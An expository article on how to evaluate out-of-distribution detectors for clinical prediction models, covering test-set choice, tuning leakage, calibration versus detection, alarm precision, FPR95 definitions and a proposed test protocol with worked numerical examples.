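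No single test can establish whether a method detects out-of-distribution (OOD) data. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that anything outside the training distribution counts as OOD, so the possibilities are infinite and researchers have to pick a dataset to represent the rest. Clinical studies have mostly used four kinds of dataset for this purpose. Some studies instead test whether the score identifies the model's errors.

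| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature multiplied by a large number | The score rises when a value becomes extreme, as a range check would | The score does not grow with distance from the data, a serious fault | Whether the detector notices odd combinations of ordinary values |
| Patient group left out of training | The group differs in a way the detector picks up | Either a weak detector or a group that overlaps with the training patients | Whether other new groups would stand out |
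| Another hospital's data | The detector responds to some difference, perhaps only in charting | A weak detector, if the two sets of records are easy to tell apart | Whether a new disease in the same hospital would stand out |
| Another type of image | Very little, since crude measurements can do the same | A serious fault | Whether the detector notices a new scanner or a rare condition |
| Labelled model errors | The score marks wrong outputs in the population tested | The score is a poor guide to which outputs to check | Whether the detector notices unfamiliar patients for whom the model happens to be right |

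A test tells us most about a detector when the detector fails an easy test or passes a hard one. If an ensemble grows more certain as a heart rate rises to 10,000 times its true value, the ensemble is flawed, because values that extreme don't overlap with the training data. Missing an unfamiliar age group is weaker evidence of a flaw, since that group's data may not differ detectably from the training data.

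The range of difficulty in a test matters more than the number of datasets. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) sorted its OOD images into three categories and tested detectors on chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. The methods did well on some categories but failed on images close to the training distribution, and a benchmark with only the easy categories would have hidden this failure.

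### Choices that flatter a detector

The simplest way to get a high score is to test on OOD data that differ from the training data in something trivial, such as how often nurses chart the heart rate. Repeating the intensive-care comparison without the 98 features that count measurements would show how much of the score depends on them.

A related problem arises when the OOD data differ from the training data in both class and source. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built a set of photographs that contain new classes but otherwise resemble the training images as closely as possible. On this set, recent detectors barely outperformed maximum class probability. The detectors were more sensitive to changes in the look of the images than to new classes, so some of their earlier success at detecting new classes probably came from the change of source. A test that uses a new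 disease recorded at a new hospital has the same weakness.

Pretraining can also inflate results. The large photograph collections used to pretrain networks may already contain images like those in the OOD set, according to *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a large image dataset for OOD detection research. A medical team that starts from a pretrained network should check what the network was trained on before describing any test image as unfamiliar.

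Tuning a detector on the same OOD data used to test it is a more direct form of leakage. Many detectors have settings such as the number of neighbours or the width of a prior, and benchmarks commonly supply some OOD data for choosing them. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that the error rates of several leading detectors vary with the set used for tuning, and that the choice of set is usually ad hoc. A hospital cannot tune on next year's abnormal patients, but it can approximate that situation by tuning on one kind of abnormality and testing on another.

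Reporting the best of many scores has a similar effect, even without tuning. Suppose a team tests 20 useless scores on 100 ID and 100 OOD patients. Each score has a true AUROC of 0.5, estimated with a standard error of about 0.04. If the scores were independent, the best of the 20 would reach about 0.58 on average. Scores computed from the same network are correlated, so the real gain is smaller, but a best AUROC of 0.58 from a long list deserves little attention until it is reproduced on new patients. The best method also often changes, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) finds no clear best method across image datasets, even after averaging.

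Averaging also hides how much a detector's performance varies between kinds of shift. Besides its 0.965 and 0.500, the autoencoder scored 0.551 on the ethnicity split of eICU. It worked very well on one kind of shift and not at all on another, but the average of the three scores, 0.67, makes it look mediocre. Adding a second foreign database with the same score of 0.965 would raise the average to 0.75 without any change to the detector.

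### Choices that condemn a detector unfairly

A held-out group may overlap so heavily with the training patients that no detector could tell the two apart. This can happen even when every feature differs significantly between them, as the example of two groups with slightly different averages showed. Ulmer and colleagues used significance tests to check that their groups were different enough, so a low AUROC on those groups is weaker evidence against the ensembles than it looks.

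The other unfair choice is to require a warning when a shift changes the inputs but the model still predicts well, as happened when the mortality models moved between MIMIC-III and eICU. Such a shift is harmless, at least for the predictions.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) used the known in-distribution and OOD labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector, then measured how well it caught classifier errors across 27 OOD datasets and two image classifiers. The detector rejected many correct predictions on shifted images and let through errors on in-distribution ones.

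Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 900 of 1,000 familiar patients and 850 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect OOD detector flags all the unfamiliar patients, but only 15% of the flagged patients were misdiagnosed, and the detector misses the 100 errors among familiar patients, out of 250 in total. A detector that overlooked half of the unfamiliar patients would score far worse on an OOD test, though the difference might matter very little in the clinic.

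Some missed harmless shifts should still count as failures, however, because a hospital learns that a shift was harmless only after it has seen the outcomes. Until then, a warning that the patients have changed is reasonable, and a team deciding when to retrain its model needs one. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a system that monitors for changes by its OOD detection, and a system that refers doubtful images to a clinician by the accuracy of its predictions on the images it does not refer.

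Monitoring is also easier because it can pool many patients, so a score that is nearly useless for one patient can be good enough for a ward. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) notes that when image quality deteriorates gradually, a system can and should judge several inputs together. In the earlier overlap example, the squared distance was only 4 higher on average in the new group, with a standard deviation of about 14 for single patients. The average over 100 patients has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an alarm set to go off for 5% of ordinary batches of that size would detect about 87% of batches from the new group.

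The in-distribution (ID) patients in a test can also distort the result, because flagging one counts as an error even when the model's prediction for that patient is wrong. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compared maximum class probability with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, using the same networks and OOD images throughout. Maximum class probability had an error rate about 28 percentage points higher than GradNorm's when the ID set included all validation images, but about 17 points lower when it included only the correctly classified ones.

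### Why good calibration under shift is not detection

Much of the early confidence in ensembles came from a benchmark that mostly measured accuracy and calibration rather than detection. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles, MC dropout, variational networks and temperature scaling on images, text and advertising records. They distorted the photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and measured how accuracy and calibration changed. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match observed rates, so that about 20% of patients with a predicted 20% risk of death die.

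The uncertainty estimates of every method got worse as the shift grew. Deep ensembles held up best on most measures, and an ensemble of five models gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling worked on unshifted data but fell behind once the shift became large. Good calibration on a hospital's own test patients is therefore weak evidence of good calibration elsewhere.

A model can be well calibrated on out-of-distribution patients but fail to detect them, or detect them but be badly calibrated. Suppose a model predicts a 5% risk of death for 500 patients from a new hospital and a 21% risk for another 500. If 25 patients in the first group and 105 in the second die, the model is perfectly calibrated. But if patients at the old hospital receive the same mix of predictions, predictive entropy can't distinguish the two hospitals, and its detection AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the model predicts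 a 50% risk for every patient with a new disease, but only 10% die. These predictions have the highest possible entropy, so detection may be close to perfect even though the predicted risks are five times too high.

In the benchmark, for example, when the methods trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on a completely different set of images, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy, but its calibration deteriorated badly on distorted photographs. The high entropy does not establish good detection, because temperature scaling can also raise the entropy of ordinary images.

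The part of Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark most relevant to hospital records is an advertising dataset with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, used to predict clicks. They replaced categories with random ones and found that ensembles usually predicted clicks best on the altered records. They reported the accuracy and confidence of the predictions, but not how well uncertainty separated altered records from originals. Meijerink and colleagues nevertheless described the benchmark as suggesting that ensembles are the best method for detecting such shifts. They also objected that the benchmark had only one tabular dataset, and that randomly changed categories do not resemble a new group of patients, who would have new combinations of features.

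An ensemble can therefore make better predictions than a single network on shifted data and still fail to flag the shift, so the disappointing hospital results of 2020 contradict the 2019 benchmark less than they seem to. Ovadia and colleagues also tested uncertainty on wholly unfamiliar data, with mixed results. Ensembles trained on photographs were suitably uncertain about pictures of house numbers, but most methods trained on handwritten digits were confident about letters. The methods also ranked differently on the digits than on the other datasets. The variational network did best under shift on the digits, but performed so poorly on the advertising data that the researchers left it out of the main comparison.

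### Guidelines written for hospital records

Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, give practical guidance on choosing test groups for patient records. They point out that every clinical study already has a list of patients it excluded. Those patients were unsuitable for the model, their data are in the same system, and a detector trained on the eligible patients can score them without retraining. If there are too few excluded patients, a team can withhold a group from the training data, but this requires training a new detector for each group.

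They recommend covering three families of patients:

- Patients outside fixed criteria, such as an age limit.
- Patients outside criteria that change during a stay, such as being on a ventilator or still far from discharge.
- Patients with a new or underrepresented disease.

The most original part of the guidelines by Zadorozhny and colleagues is their use of criteria that change during a patient's stay. They use a model from Amsterdam University Medical Centers that predicts whether a patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge. The model makes sense only for patients who are about to leave, so running it on a patient's second day would be too early, even if the hospital and type of patient were right. Zadorozhny and colleagues trained detectors on each patient's last day and tested them on earlier days. For five of the six detectors, the AUROC rose with the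 number of days left before discharge. This graded test is more informative than a single split because it checks whether a detector ranks the days in the right order as well as whether it separates two groups.

They also recommend using SHAP, a method that divides a score among the input features, to see why a detector flags a patient. One check is to split the patients by a single feature, such as heart rate, and see whether SHAP ranks that feature highly. Another is to show clinicians the most abnormal patients along with the features responsible. This would expose a detector that depends on charting frequency, although SHAP spreads the score across correlated features, which makes the cause harder to identify. Speed also matters if the explanation has to appear at the bedside, and the autoencoder and PPCA were almost 30 times faster than the other detectors.

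If few patients in the training data died, a detector may treat dying patients as abnormal, even though they are the patients the model most needs to handle. An overall false-alarm rate hides this problem. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a detector for image classifiers that, with a single threshold, raised false alarms for under 1% of ordinary images in one class and almost 17% in another. Using a separate threshold for each class brought every rate close to 5%. A team building a mortality model should at least report false alarms separately for patients who died and patients who survived.

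The experiments that illustrate the guidelines have weaknesses. Two of the groups were very small, with four patients who died in intensive care and had an autopsy and six who died there and did not. With only four OOD patients, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.14. The best detector, a normalizing flow, scored above 0.90 for patients with confirmed COVID-19 and for those with suspected COVID-19. However, the public version of the Amsterdam data covers 2003 to 2016. If the training patients came from those years, treatment and equipment had changed for several years before the COVID-19 patients were admitted, and those changes could explain the high scores. The equally high score for suspected cases fits that explanation. Patients from 2020 without COVID-19 would be the natural control.

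Zadorozhny and colleagues advise teams to use density-based detectors instead of a classifier's uncertainty, but they did not test plain ensembles, MC dropout or variational networks, so that advice rests on the earlier studies. They also suggested that normalizing flows might fail less often on tabular data than on images. A later benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues gives reason not to rely on this, because a flow did worse than chance on patients from unfamiliar care units. The guidelines do not cover how to combine the results of several tests to choose a detector. I know of no good general answer, since a hospital mostly concerned about broken sensors should weigh the tests differently from one concerned about new diseases.

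### How many alarms are right

AUROC does not depend on how common OOD patients are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients are OOD, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 40% of the other 990. On average, it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 0.4 × 990 = 396 false ones, so only about 2.3% of its alarms (9.5 / 405.5) are correct.

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, gives the general formula:

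precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD, TPR is the share of those that the detector catches, and FPR is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. With equal numbers of OOD and ordinary patients, as in many test sets, the same detector has a precision of 70%. Nothing about it has changed except the company it keeps.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect in economic data. One detector's precision was 100% and 91% in two pools where most cases were positive, but 18% in a pool where about one in ten cases was positive. The formula predicted the last figure almost exactly. Precision measured at one hospital therefore does not predict precision at another with a different share of abnormal patients.

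The clinical example is troubling because its detector is good by the usual standard. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 95% of out-of-distribution cases at a 40% false-alarm rate corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91. For half of its alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.998. Few results on realistic patient groups come close to that.

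A hospital can instead accept fewer detections to reduce false alarms. With the same AUROC of 0.91, a stricter threshold that flags 5% of ordinary patients would catch about 60% of the OOD ones. That means six correct alarms and about 50 false ones, a precision of 11%. This may be tolerable if an alarm only adds a note beside the predicted risk, but less so if a consultant has to review every flagged patient.

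### The false-positive rate at 95% detection

Because a ward has to work with one threshold, many studies report not only AUROC but also the false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95). This is the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example above it is 40%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes that a perfect detector has an FPR95 of 0 and a useless one has about 95%, so a detector with an FPR95 of 80% is nearly useless, even though 80% may look like a high score.

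*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) compared definitions of FPR95 and found that some papers count OOD inputs as positive and others count ID inputs. If ID is positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged but can change FPR95 a great deal.

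Suppose 90 of 100 OOD patients score higher than every ordinary patient, and the other ten are spread evenly among the ordinary patients. The AUROC is 0.95. To catch 95 OOD patients, the threshold has to drop to the ordinary patients' median score, so the false-alarm rate is 50%. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ordinary patients misses about 9.5% of the OOD patients. One paper could therefore report an FPR95 of 50% and another 9.5% for the same detector on the same patients.

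A metric's name is a poor guide to which class it treats as positive. *No True State-of-the-Art?* treats ID as positive and calls the false-alarm rate at 95% detection "FNR@95", while noting that earlier work calls the same quantity FPR@95. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* also treats ID as positive but uses the name FPR95. Azizmalayeri and colleagues define the measure without saying which class is positive. The autoencoder's 73% on patients from unfamiliar care units is a false-alarm rate if OOD is positive, but the share of those patients it missed if ID is positive. Readers need to find each paper's definition before comparing results, and have reason to distrust the comparison if they can't.

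Fixing the share of ordinary patients flagged is more practical for a hospital, because it can set that threshold from its own records. Fixing the share of OOD patients caught requires data from OOD patients. It also gives each OOD dataset its own threshold, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues regard as fundamentally out of line with real use. For each of two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, they set a single threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary images, which made differences between OOD sets visible. ODIN, a refined version of maximum class probability, missed 4% of one OOD set, 11% of another and 51% of a third, on which its AUROC was 0.90. SNGP missed 14%, 5% and 5% of the same sets.

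### A test protocol

A team can avoid most of these problems with a few additions to the usual experiment. None of the additions requires a new method, and most need only data the team already has.

1. Choose the model, the score and the threshold before looking at the OOD results. Set the threshold on ordinary validation patients. If a detector needs OOD examples for tuning, use a kind of abnormality that does not appear in the test.
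2. Test several kinds of shift: corrupted values, patients excluded from the study, at least one group left out of training, and another site. Where possible, run each split in both directions to expose a score that only follows severity of illness.
3. Train a control classifier on labelled ID and OOD patients, and test it on different patients from both groups. Its AUROC is an approximate ceiling for the detectors.
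4. Run a simple density baseline such as PPCA as a floor. An ensemble that cannot beat it has not earned its extra cost as a detector.
5. Report every group and every random seed separately, along with the number of false alarms expected at a realistic share of OOD patients.
6. Measure the clinical model's accuracy on each OOD group.

The control classifier is only an approximate ceiling because it may be badly trained or have too few patients to learn from. It may also succeed for a trivial reason, so the team should look at which features it uses.

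A detector's measured performance can vary widely with the random seed used in training. In the benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, the energy score of a ResNet trained on MIMIC-IV had an average AUROC of 0.385 on eICU patients, with a standard deviation of 0.27 over five runs, so a team that trained only one network could have reported a moderately useful detector or a very poor one. Results also vary with the training method. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studies this by comparing 56 versions of the same network, trained on the same photographs in different ways. It also scores ordinary images that the model classified correctly separately from those it misclassified, which avoids penalising a detector for flagging the model's mistakes.

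The table gives invented AUROCs to show how the parts of the protocol work together.

| Control classifier | Density baseline | Ensemble | Clinical model on the OOD group | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | As accurate as before | The groups probably overlap, so the test is no evidence against the ensemble |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | Less accurate | The ensemble failed where a simple method worked |
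| 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.54 | Less accurate | The groups differ, but in a way that neither method picked up from the training patients alone |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | As accurate as before | The ensemble missed a real shift that did little harm to the predictions |

Filling in the column for the clinical model takes the most patients. A group of 300 with a death rate of 13% contains 39 deaths, and a mortality AUROC of 0.85 measured on that group has a standard error of about 0.04. A true fall from 0.85 to 0.80 could easily go unnoticed, so one small group is not enough evidence to call a shift harmless.
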